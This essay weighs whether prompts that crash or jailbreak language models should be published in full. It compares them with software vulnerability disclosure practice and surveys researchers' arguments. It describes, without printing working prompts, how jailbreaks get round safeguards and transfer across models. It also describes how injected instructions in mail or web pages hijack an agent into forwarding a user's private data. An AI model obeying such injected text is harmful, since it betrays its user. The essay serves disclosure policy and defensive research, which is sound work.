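# Should prompts that crash or jailbreak language models be published in full?

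## Crash prompts, jailbreaks and the rules of software disclosure

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Some prompts crash the service that runs the model. Others, called jailbreaks, draw out material that the vendor (the company or project that makes the model) has tried to block. Someone who finds either kind can report it to the vendor, as people who find security holes in ordinary software usually do. Just after the report, the prompt still works, and as far as the finder can tell, nobody else knows about it. The finder then has to decide whether and when to make it public.

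People in computer security have argued for decades over whether to publish flaws in full. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes disclosure as a process in which people keep asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". The guide is for people who handle flaws in code, and whether its advice applies to prompts depends on three disputed questions: whether a vendor can fix the flaw that a prompt exploits, whether publication makes the vendor fix it sooner, and whether publication gives the prompt to people who would never have found it themselves.

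### Three kinds of flaw

A crash prompt is an input that makes a language model service stop, hang or produce endless or useless output. It violates availability, the property that a service is there when people need it. The other users suffer first, along with whoever pays for the wasted computing time. If the vendor runs the model on its own machines, the vendor has the outage and can end it. Many models also run elsewhere, in the hands of operators: organisations that run the model or its supporting software on their own machines and must install fixes themselves. An operator stays exposed until it has done so. (The fault may lie in the model or in the ordinary software around it, which matters a good deal for repair.)

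A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, which violates the vendor's content rules. The service runs normally and the user gets what they asked for, so any harm falls on outsiders, such as the target of a fraudulent letter. Many jailbreaks produce nothing worse than a rude joke. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because they work across a wide range of blocked requests.

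In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them against its user's interest. The user is the victim and loses control over their own assistant, which might forward their private mail to a stranger. The attacker needs only a way to put text in front of the model, not access to the user's account.

The practices of software security suit crash prompts and prompt injections fairly well, since each involves an attacker, a victim and a system that failed between them, but they suit jailbreaks badly, and reporting channels reflect this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. They found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme, and directs content violations, which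 would normally include the output of a jailbreak, to separate channels. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed or which one to use. Many jailbreaks therefore end up on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly", as they put it, and publishing the whole jailbreak prompt is already common practice.

Longpre and colleagues prefer the broad word "flaw", which they define as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The term covers all three kinds. Its breadth is a drawback because a rule that suits a crash prompt may not suit a jailbreak, but it keeps people who find jailbreaks in the discussion.

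Someone who tests a crash prompt on a live service may break the vendor's rules by doing so. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner organisations from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued joint advice to vendors, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It lists denial-of-service attacks, which are attempts to make a service unavailable, among the activities that a vendor may forbid to researchers. Confirming a crash prompt on a live service is a small attack of this kind. The advice also recommends that vendors promise "safe harbour", which means treating good-faith research under their policies as authorised. That promise may not reassure someone who has already broken one of the policy's terms. Such a person might well prefer to report anonymously, but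 only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues allow it.

### How software arrived at deadlines

In the early years of the internet, people who found a software flaw mostly told only the vendor and perhaps the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University. Householder and colleagues, who worked there, write that CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability reports since its founding in 1988. A coordinator takes a report from a finder, contacts the affected vendors and helps them agree on a fix and a date. This is most useful when the finder is inexperienced, when many vendors share the flaw, or when the parties are in dispute.

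Vendors had their own reasons to keep flaws secret. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* mentions trade secrets, fear of bad press, and the hope that attackers will not discover flaws that nobody talks about. It also notes that data on how well secrecy works are hard to get, because the flaws are hidden by definition.

Impatience with this arrangement, and with CERT/CC in particular, led to the mailing list Bugtraq, which opened in November 1993 and published details of flaws whether or not the vendor had responded. Bugtraq became the main forum of the full disclosure movement, which favored publishing everything needed to reproduce a flaw, usually including a working demonstration called a proof of concept. Supporters argued that full disclosure let customers judge the products they had bought, protect themselves and press the vendor for a repair, and that it let other researchers check the claim.

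CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. It announced on Bugtraq that it would disclose every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, except in unusual circumstances (CERT/CC 2000). Government Technology reported that the center would still not publish "exploits", the code that shows how to use a flaw.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period before publication. It allows earlier publication if attackers are already using a flaw, and later publication if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC also reserves the right not to publish a report at all. It argues that a shorter period would not help much because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that keeping flaws secret permanently leaves the people who find them feeling that they can get a vendor to act only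 by going public themselves.

This middle course is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period called the embargo. Many people still say "responsible disclosure", a term that CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects as too vague.

The best-known embargo is 90 days, and Google's security research team, Project Zero, did the most to popularise it. Its researchers had worked for over a decade with vendors choosing the disclosure date. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team adopted a deadline that vendors could not move. In February 2015 Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline to the whole company, citing Yahoo's 90-day rule and the 120 days allowed by ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source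 software, also sets a maximum of 90 days. The figure is only a convention. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any stated period as the start of a negotiation.

From 2021 the team followed a more elaborate rule, Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it did, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Otherwise, the team published them on day 90. For example, the details of a bug patched on day 83 would be published on day 113.

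On 13 November 2026 the team replaced this scheme with one that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls "Full X". Details now appear a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of when the flaw is fixed. The few exceptions are flaws that attackers already use, flaws that others have made public, cases where the vendor asks for earlier publication, and rare cases such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. With the period set at 90 days, the change is smaller than it sounds. A vendor that patches on day 47 gets 13 more days before publication than under the old scheme, and one that patches on day 83 gets 23 fewer. The next two steps tighten the rules more.

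| Who publishes | Days from report to publication | In force |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | since October 2000 |
| Project Zero | 90 | since 13 November 2026 |
| Project Zero | 60 | from 2 February 2027 |
| Project Zero | 30 | from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, for flaws it finds in other people's software | 90 | for reports made before 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, for the same | 30 if severity is high or critical, otherwise 45 | for reports made from 1 January 2027 |

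Both organisations say they shortened the periods because of AI. Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers to find flaws, which makes rediscovery (someone else independently finding a flaw that the vendor and finder are keeping private) more likely. Attackers can also use a released patch to identify the flaw it fixes almost immediately, so the 30 days of quiet after a fix had come to offer "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) adds that models now help to write the fixes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes a critic of the change, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects overworked software maintainers to "burn out and give up".

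None of these periods was set with prompts in mind. Even Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* deals with flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and a separate policy generally covers flaws reported to Anthropic. The reasoning behind the periods also applies only in part to prompts. Much of it concerns patches, which have to reach millions of machines and which attackers can reverse-engineer in the meantime. A vendor that hosts its own model can change it in one place, so users have nothing to install and attackers have no patch to study. Where operators run the model or its serving software themselves, the reasoning about patches still largely applies.

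### Advisory and proof of concept

A report of a software flaw normally has two parts. The advisory is a public notice that lists the product, the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and what people should do about it. The proof of concept demonstrates the flaw for the vendor's engineers, who need to see it happen before they can repair it. CERT/CC uses the term "limited disclosure" for publishing the advisory and withholding the proof of concept. This is meant to slow attackers down until a fix is in place while giving users enough information to protect themselves.

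The separation works because turning a description of a software flaw into an attack takes a lot of work, and the same is often true of a demonstration. Project Zero defends releasing its proof-of-concept code on this ground. An attack on a modern phone or browser usually needs a chain of several flaws, and the team typically publishes one of them. Making that one usable would take substantial further work, and a person with the skill to do it could usually have managed without the publication.

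With a prompt, the text the vendor needs to reproduce the flaw is the same text a misuser would paste into the chat window, and pasting takes no skill. Project Zero says that attackers who reuse published flaws tend to wait for ones that need only a little extra work. A working jailbreak needs almost none, at least until the vendor responds. So even if the team's argument for publishing code is sound, it doesn't automatically apply to prompts.

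Advisories can also reveal too much. Most readers can do nothing with a notice that a program mishandles memory when it opens a certain type of image, but a reader who learns in one sentence how a jailbreak works may be able to write their own version and try it within a minute. The risk depends on the flaw. A jailbreak that relies on a general ploy still works when paraphrased, so describing the ploy is nearly the same as publishing the prompt. A prompt that works only because of an exact, peculiar string of characters is much safer to describe, since the description does not contain the string.

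Householder and colleagues caution that telling people about a problem without telling them specifically what to do about it can favour attackers for as long as the problem lasts. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot cannot patch it, but an operator can filter inputs, cap the length of answers or take a feature offline. An advisory about a crash prompt in widely installed software is therefore clearly useful to the operators who run it, while an advisory about a jailbreak in a single company's chatbot is mainly of interest to other researchers, business customers and people who want to use the jailbreak.

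### A ladder of disclosure

For prompts, then, six levels of detail are easier to work with than the choice between "advisory" and "advisory plus proof of concept", which is too coarse. Each level includes what the previous levels reveal.

1. **That a flaw exists.** The public learns which vendor has received a report, about which product and when. Project Zero began to do this for software in a trial in July 2025: within about a week of each report, as Willis (2025) announced, the team names the vendor, the product, the filing date and the day the deadline expires.
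2. **Its class and effect.** A notice might read: "A crash prompt causes this service to produce endless output; other users lose access until a restart."
3. **Its mechanism.** The finder explains why the input has that effect, and which part of the model or its surrounding software fails.
4. **A redacted example.** Readers see the shape of the prompt with the parts that make it work removed.
5. **The full prompt.** Anyone can copy it and try it.
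6. **A tool that automates it.** The finder releases a program that sends the prompt, rewords it when the vendor blocks one version, or applies it to any request the user supplies.

"Published in full" means the fifth or sixth rung. A software advisory usually stops at the second or third.

Some steps help an attacker much more than others. The first, announcing that a flaw exists, gives away almost nothing. Project Zero argues that every sufficiently complex program contains flaws, so the news that one more has turned up is of no practical use. The same surely goes for the news that a chatbot has a jailbreak. The fifth step can still leave an attacker with much work to do if the flaw is in code, but for a prompt it gives away the attack itself. When the prompt relies on a general ploy, the third step reveals almost as much, so two finders who both say they "published the technique but not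 the prompt" may have given away very different amounts.

The ladder measures only how much detail is disclosed, not who receives it or when. A finder can send the vendor the full prompt on the first day while giving the public only the detail on the second rung. A vendor can also warn only its customers, in private, though CERT/CC considers this impractical for widely used or open-source software. The public can also get more detail later. Anthropic, for example, generally waits about 30 days after a patch becomes available before it publishes full technical details of flaws it finds in other people's software, so that users can install the fix first.

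Views on what the finder should do fall into roughly three camps. The first would have the finder publish the working prompt in full, with or without advance notice to the vendor, so that anyone can test the claim and the vendor comes under pressure to act. The second would give the working prompt only to the vendor and perhaps a few trusted researchers, and would show the public nothing beyond the fourth rung. The third would have a coordinator that is neither finder nor vendor hold the prompt under embargo for a fixed period, inform every vendor whose models are affected and then release it. Various proposals for such a coordinator now exist in AI. The first and third camps can agree that the prompt should eventually be published and disagree only about when, whereas the second would never publish it.

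## The case for publishing the full prompt

Security practitioners and academic researchers have both argued for publishing working prompts, for different reasons. The practitioners draw on the history of software and are mostly concerned with prompt injection. The researchers work mainly on jailbreaks and want to repeat each other's experiments. Neither group focuses on crash prompts, so their arguments apply only partly to them.

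### Prompts as malware samples

The security researcher Michael Bargury made the most sweeping argument in April 2025, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. Vendors of AI agents, models that can act for a user by reading mail or browsing the web, ask finders to report successful prompt injections privately. Bargury thinks this procedure is wrong for the flaw, because "prompt injection can't be fixed". A vendor can block the reported prompt, but another one will turn up, often on the same day. Calling the flaw fixed is then harmful, because defenders relax while the agent remains as exposed as before. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it can do for its user. Bargury therefore regards the exposure as a design choice that trades safety for power, and he wants the people affected by that choice to see its consequences.

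An early case fits his account. Preamble, an AI safety company, privately told OpenAI about prompt injection in the model GPT-3 on 3 May 2022. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says there was no quick fix, and the flaw still existed months later when other researchers found it and it spread on Twitter. Preamble released its own report on 22 September 2022, more than four months after telling OpenAI, according to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). This is a single case, told by a company that wants credit for the discovery, but nothing in it suggests that users gained from the wait.

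Bargury argues that defenders should treat prompts the way they treat malware, which is an inherent risk of any general-purpose operating system. Defenders share each new malware variant publicly as soon as they can, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple. Nobody considers malware "fixed" because one variant has been added to a blocklist.

The comparison fails because defenders share the malware "or rather its hash", as Bargury himself writes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone who has the same file can compute the same hash and recognise the match, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. A public list of hashes therefore helps defenders and gives attackers nothing to run, whereas a published prompt is the attack itself. Publishing a hash of the prompt instead would be nearly useless, because adding a comma changes the hash and usually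 leaves the attack working.

People who exchange hostile prompts as threat intelligence already share them in different forms. The software company Filigran offers a connector that imports the raw text of each prompt from PromptIntel, a platform for sharing them. dogesec, another developer of threat-intelligence tools, considers matching on exact text brittle and prefers to share detection rules, which describe what to look for in a prompt's behaviour. Much like a malware hash, a detection rule lets a defender recognise an attack without receiving a copy, though a detailed rule may still reveal the technique. The malware model therefore supports fast and wide sharing, but defenders need not share the working text.

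Other practitioners think some fixes are possible. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) argues that the root cause usually lies in the application built around the model, and that developers who fix it there protect their users and can stop dealing with prompts one at a time. He estimates that about 5% of cases are exceptions, such as a security tool that reads activity logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs may get the model to ignore a real threat, and no change to the architecture rules that out.

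Bargury could accept much of this. He allows that vendors sometimes make risky design choices by mistake, and says that disclosures should then be "about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt". But this weakens the case for publishing the prompt, because a finder can report that an agent had access to files it should never have reached and leave out the text that exploited that access. Bargury wants public examples mainly to persuade organisations, which he thinks will not understand the risk until they see something "visceral". A recording of an agent mailing a customer's files to a stranger would surely persuade them at least as well as the prompt that caused it.

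Bargury's argument also doesn't cover every case in this question. He writes that disclosure helps when a vulnerability can be fixed, so the ordinary disclosure rules apply to a crash prompt with a fixable cause. Jailbreaks mostly endanger outsiders who never chose the product, and better information for customers does little to protect them.

### What attackers already have

Miessler (2025), who works in security testing, replies in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* to Disesdi Susanna Cox, who concludes that publishing these attacks only helps attackers, since the attacks cannot be patched. Miessler agrees that they cannot be patched and that no defence will be complete, but he thinks real examples still help defenders. He argues that controls that stopped 50 to 90% of attacks would significantly reduce risk, and that people design better controls once they know how attackers work. In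 his view, secrecy does little to hinder serious attackers, because they have long known how to build programs that combine and vary attack strings. He adds that he and many others can now get a model to write such a program with one request.

Failure-First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* says the strongest argument for disclosure is that attackers already know the techniques, as some of the best-known ones have been public since 2022. The research project behind the paper has catalogued 82 jailbreak techniques and tested them on 190 models.

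Miessler's evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers is weak. He had his own AI system research the question, using more than 64 agents to argue the two positions. He calls the results "mixed" but says they favored defenders. Such an exercise may produce good arguments, but it doesn't measure the effects of openness.

If attackers can generate working prompts whenever they like, defenders can run the same programs against their own systems, so one more published prompt is of little use to either side. It helps defenders only if their own tools would have missed it, in which case it is probably new to many attackers too. Miessler does not address this objection, though a reply could start from his remark that AI applications, including hobby and start-up projects, are multiplying very quickly. Some of their developers may have no testing team, and a ready-made collection of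 attacks could help them run tests they would otherwise skip. That is a good reason to publish a library of known techniques, but a weaker reason to publish a prompt that, as far as the finder can tell, nobody else has.

He relies on the precedent of Metasploit, a free toolkit of working attacks on software flaws, which HD Moore helped launch in 2003. By about 2006 it held more than 150 attacks, according to CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?* Moore recalls in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that critics dismissed version 2.0 as a "script kiddie tool", meaning a tool for people who run attacks they could not write. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* describes a more serious worry, that attackers could use a released exploit faster than organisations could patch their dozens or even tens of thousands of systems.

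Moore defended the project, according to CRN, by arguing that without working exploits, testers could not do their jobs, makers of intrusion-detection systems could not write reliable signatures, and administrators would "have to blindly trust that a patch installation actually worked". The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009, and it remained in use. Security professionals evidently came to tolerate the tool, but its survival does not show whether its critics were wrong about the harm.

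The timing of Moore's releases matters more for the comparison. He told InformationWeek's *Q&A* that he typically waited for a patch but made exceptions for slow vendors. He did publish some attacks before a patch existed, and in July 2006 he released a browser flaw every day. In 2013 he described a more regular schedule to Global Security Mag's *Jack Koziol, Rapid7*. Rapid7 gave the vendor 15 days, then informed CERT, which allowed another 45. Moore usually waited 30 more days after the advisory before adding the attack to Metasploit. The total was about 90 days, much the same as the embargoes that Google and others adopted. Metasploit is therefore mostly a precedent for delayed publication.

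It also depended on patches. When administrators complained that people could now break into their systems, Moore answered, "Well, you should patch your systems." Users of a hosted chatbot have no patch to install, and if Miessler is right, the vendor cannot completely fix these flaws either. The comparison works better for crash prompts that affect software operators run themselves.

Miessler also admits that he and his friends who test clients' AI systems don't publish the specific prompts that worked on those clients, though they may share a technique or a category. He says this to defend testers against the charge that they endanger their clients. But a prompt just reported to a vendor is much more like a client's prompt than like an entry in a library of old attacks. A tester owes a client confidentiality and an independent finder may owe a vendor nothing, but both have the same practical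 reason to keep the prompt private, which is that it still works on somebody's system.

### Repeating the result

Researchers have the most direct need for the exact text. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many jailbreak studies could not be reproduced because researchers withheld the prompts, used closed code or relied on commercial services that kept changing. They built a public benchmark around 100 kinds of misuse, with open prompts as a founding principle. It stores each attack's prompts, the model's responses and the verdicts on whether the attack succeeded.

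Chao and colleagues ran the most popular hand-written template from a public jailbreak site on four models. It succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna, an open model, and never on the other three, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so popular. Outsiders with only a description of the template could not have run this test. The team also used saved prompts to compare defences on identical inputs. Prompts from one automated attack succeeded on 78% of requests to an unprotected GPT-4, and on 56%, 70% and 10% with three different defences in place.

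The group shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before release. It gave three reasons for publishing: code for most of the attacks was already public, most of the information the prompts were meant to elicit was available through search engines, and developers could make models more resistant by training them on the prompts. The claim about search engines applied to the models of 2024 and to a limited set of requests. It would not cover a universal jailbreak of a model that can provide information unavailable through search engines.

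Some conferences require authors to share the materials needed to reproduce their work. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who did not share their research materials publicly faced immediate rejection from the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference in the field, even after conditional acceptance. For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes acceptance conditional on releasing all submitted materials that can be made public.

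Both sets of rules allow authors to withhold some materials. The 2026 artifact instructions include zero-day exploits, which attack flaws with no known remedy, among the materials USENIX may excuse authors from sharing. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep materials private, though authors should still show them to the reviewers if they can. ACM CCS, another large security conference, lets authors cite disclosure concerns or the risks of releasing adversarial methods. Under these rules, researchers must justify withholding a prompt, but they don't have to publish one that still works.

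Even the exact prompt is limited evidence of a flaw in a closed model. Many vendors update these models silently, so researchers cannot confirm that a behaviour persists from one version to the next, as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out. If a published prompt fails a month later, a reader cannot tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, the model changed for other reasons, or the flaw never existed. Readers also need to know how the finder judged success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording the version of the automated judge, how its scores were processed and the rules for selecting requests. A prompt is better evidence when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download a copy that never changes. But no vendor can patch those copies centrally, so people can use the prompt to misuse them for as long as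 anyone keeps a copy.

The most developed objection comes from people who run a benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium, and withheld the prompts, the templates and the code. They were worried about misuse, but they also argue that developers can train a model on published prompts, which raises its score without making it more robust. If the prompts were published, anyone could repeat the test, but a good result would no longer mean much. The team keeps the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

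This would answer the researchers' complaint if access were wide enough. Maple and colleagues report that access so far has included a review of the attack implementations by one member organisation of the consortium, which falls short of independent replication. The results are worth checking, because three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The team lists possible causes ranging from real robustness to errors by the automated judge, and outsiders cannot tell which of them apply without seeing the prompts and answers.

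### Judging the product

Buyers and the public also complain that most of what they know about a product's safety comes from the company that sells it. Bargury doubts that vendors will hold back powerful features for the sake of safety "without public scrutiny". Failure-First argues that deployers will not test for failures that nobody has documented, and reports that it gave 8 of the 10 providers it assessed a red rating for resistance to attack.

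Vendors test their models, often by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. But *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that practices vary widely and few standards exist, so two companies that both report a successful exercise may have done very different things. Some results also go unpublished. A participant in an exercise held in autumn 2024 writes in *unofficial publication* (2025) that nobody released the group's report on the exploits it had used, and that the public heard about the work only when Wired covered it the following August.

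In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of posts on prompt injections he had found, each with notes on how he had reported the problem. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, writes that vendors fixed some of the flaws but that an "alarming number" remained open after a report. Posts like these give buyers a useful record of the product, the harm, the date of the report and the vendor's response, all of which can be published without the prompt.

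MLCommons also gave each of its eight models an overall grade without releasing an attack. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the same requests in jailbreak form. MLCommons does not report how individual models performed on particular kinds of request, such as those about weapons, so buyers lack that detail. Maple and colleagues withhold those results because their automated judge still makes too many errors for them to state proper margins of error. Publishing the prompts would not correct the judge's errors, but it would let others look for them.

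If the finder publishes only a description of the prompt, readers have to take the finder's word instead of the vendor's. If the vendor says the prompt never worked, or worked only in some unrealistic setting, the full text lets anyone with an account try it. The accountability argument does need the exact text when the vendor disputes the finding, but the text may not need to be public. An auditor or a journalist could run the prompt, keep dated records of the output and report what happened. For a hosted model, that is arguably better evidence than publication, because a vendor can quietly block the prompt on the day it appears and then point out that it does not work. But the public needs a reason to trust whoever does the checking, and a finder who cannot get anyone to check has a stronger claim to publish.

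### Who needs the exact words

The arguments for publication cover several different purposes, and the exact prompt matters much more for some of them than for others.

| Purpose | Would a description do? | Who needs the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning users and buyers | Yes | Nobody beyond the finder and the vendor |
| Redesigning an application to limit the damage | Usually, if it covers the mechanism | Perhaps the developers, for testing |
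| Recognising the attack in incoming text | Partly; a detection rule is better | Whoever writes and tests the rule |
| Checking that the finder's claim is true | No | At least one independent checker |
| Comparing models or defences on the same input | No | The researchers who run the comparison |
| Confirming a fix | No | The vendor, and any operators who install it |

In most rows, few people need the prompt, and a finder could send it to them directly. The clearest exception is a fix that many operators have to install. Nobody has a complete list of the organisations that run a popular open-source program, so a finder cannot send each of them a crash prompt to test the fix. Moore's argument about blind trust in patches applies here almost unchanged, and it supports publishing the full prompt once a fix exists.

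For jailbreaks, a description can be closer to the prompt itself than the table suggests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers on jailbreaks into running attacks. The system reproduced 30 attacks, 8 of them from the text of the paper alone, and the success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. Some of those papers may have printed their templates, so the result doesn't show that a bare summary is enough. Fang and colleagues also warn that small changes in wording can alter how an attack performs, so nobody can use a description to confirm that a vendor has fixed a particular prompt. But a paper detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the experiment can give an attacker most of what the prompt would.

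## The case for withholding the working prompt

A person who finds a flaw may want the public to know about it but see no reason to publish the prompt that exploits it. They send the full prompt to the vendor and tell everyone else which product is affected, what the flaw does and how serious it is. The prompt stays private even after the vendor responds, with no deadline for releasing it. This position suits jailbreaks and prompt injections better than crash prompts, because its supporters mostly start from the claim that nobody can repair the flaw.

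### What a blocked prompt is still worth

Disesdi Susanna Cox argued for withholding prompts in a November 2025 essay, "AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem", which criticized testing firms for posting their prompt libraries online. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping from an opponent whatever would help them.) Miessler, who disputes her argument, quotes her reasoning that no patch exists for these attacks, and that hardening a model against even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variants. An attacker can take a prompt, even one the vendor already blocks, and keep changing it slightly until a version gets through.

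If that is right, withholding a prompt until it has been blocked only postpones the harm. Unlike a software exploit, which is useless against a patched machine, a blocked prompt still helps people write the next one.

Cox returned to the subject in June 2026 in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*. She calls published prompts "easily iterable starting points for attackers", who would otherwise have to guess where to begin. She also claims support from a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency. By her account, he proved that every guardrail (a rule or filter meant to keep a model within bounds) has some prompt that breaks it.

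The proof supports Cox's case less than she thinks. It shows that a breaking prompt exists, but not how long it takes to find one. Withholding prompts makes sense only if the search is hard and a known prompt makes it much easier, since otherwise a published library would save attackers little effort. Cox does assert this, writing that slight changes to a tested prompt will "virtually always be enough to craft novel attacks". But that is a claim about how attackers search, and a proof that no guardrail is complete cannot settle it.

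Michael Bargury, who wants finders to share prompts as freely as malware samples, agrees with Cox that nobody can fix the flaw. They disagree about how much one more published prompt helps an attacker, but they could both be right because they have different attackers in mind. Bargury thinks it helps very little, since another working prompt usually turns up the same day. In *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), a post on his blog, mbgsec, he reports that his team has compromised every AI system it has observed, each within hours. A published prompt saves a team like that a few hours of work. Cox pictures an attacker who is guessing at random, for whom the same prompt might make the difference between failing and succeeding.

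Bargury also thinks public examples alert defenders to the danger, but Cox says that disclosing successful prompts "does nothing to make anyone safer". Cox recommends continuous monitoring designed around the threats to a particular system, which doesn't depend on a public list of prompts. Miessler replies that partial defences still help, but this mainly supports publishing techniques, not exact prompts.

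Although Cox argues for secrecy, her *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026) sets out a general method for finding a system's weak points, which she says attackers can also use. She says that she spent more than a year warning the heads of AI security companies, that they ignored her, and that publishing was her "only way forward". Supporters of full disclosure said much the same about software vendors in the 1990s. Her method takes engineering work to use, so it offers little to someone who wants a prompt to paste. But she thinks that a hostile state could run it against many targets at once, and that such actors most likely already have. Her case for secrecy is therefore more convincing for unskilled attackers than for skilled ones.

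Security researchers don't generally accept that an unfixable flaw must stay secret, but a flaw they publish can be harder to exploit than a chatbot jailbreak. In June 2026 the research firm Paradigm Shift published complete working code for a flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). Paradigm Shift had reported the flaw to Apple and coordinated the disclosure with the company. No software update can repair the flaw because it is in the hardware. But an attacker needs the device in hand and a small extra computer to use it, according to Sims's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*. These requirements limit the damage, whereas anyone with an account can try a jailbreak of a public chatbot from anywhere.

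### The work left for the attacker

How many people can use a published attack depends on how much work is left for them to do, and people who find software flaws can often control this. On 17 November 2026 the research firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a serious flaw in the software that runs Java programs, because word of it had leaked. Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes that afternoon. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Calif then explained the flaw in detail but withheld its exploits for specific applications, and that every target needs its own custom setup. Anyone using the write-up to attack a particular company would still have had to work out that setup, which gave the company some time to install the fix.

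People can use a published jailbreak immediately. Even those who could never adapt an exploit to a company's server can paste a paragraph into a chat window, so publication adds far more potential misusers than it would for Java4Shell. Most of them will not want to do harm, but the argument for withholding the prompt requires only a few who do and who would not have found it on their own.

The contrast with software may be fading. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack-simulation team, writes that six years ago an inexperienced attacker had to read a published technique carefully, set up a lab and debug the failures, which gave defenders time. He thinks AI models are now removing that delay, partly because their makers train them on public security research. He notes that some conference speakers already describe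 a technique without releasing all the code.

If Fussell is right, software exploits are becoming more like prompts, and people who find such exploits have more reason to withhold them. But his observation also weakens the case for publishing a jailbreak's technique while withholding its text. Software already exists that turns research papers on jailbreaks into running attacks, and if a model could do the same from a short description, withholding the text would matter less each year. A finder who wanted to keep a jailbreak from unskilled people might then have to publish only its class and effect.

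### Models whose makers were never told

Someone who reports a prompt to one vendor leaves other companies unwarned, though the prompt may work on their models too. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), a study by researchers in Italy, tested 20 hand-written prompts on 25 models from nine providers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI. Each prompt was sent as a single message. The prompts succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time against some providers' models.

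If the researchers had told only one of the nine companies, waited for it to respond and then published the prompts, they would have given the public a working attack on the other eight companies' models. Software has a similar problem when many products share a faulty component, but a software vendor can look up whether its product contains that component. There is no such list for jailbreaks, so someone who finds one can learn which models it affects only by trying it on them, and each trial may break another company's terms.

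Some of the affected models may be open-weight. Maple and colleagues consider an attack especially risky to publish if it transfers between models or works on models that nobody can patch centrally.

How well prompts transfer between models varies widely, however. The popular template that the JailbreakBench team tested worked on only one of four models. The poetry study dates from November 2025, and vendors have since replaced many of the models it covered. Someone who finds a prompt should therefore test whether it transfers before citing transfer as a reason for secrecy. If it does transfer, that is at least as strong a reason to tell more vendors privately as it is to never publish.

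### What publication would add

By the time publication is considered, the vendor normally has the exact prompt and can test any fix against it. Most other readers can act only on what kind of flaw it is and what it does. A company deciding whether to let an assistant read its mail needs to know that hidden instructions can take the assistant over, and the wording of one successful attack adds almost nothing to that. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether each release only records that a weakness exists or makes it much easier to exploit. A working prompt almost always makes the weakness easier to exploit, but a notice that describes only the kind of flaw and its effect usually doesn't.

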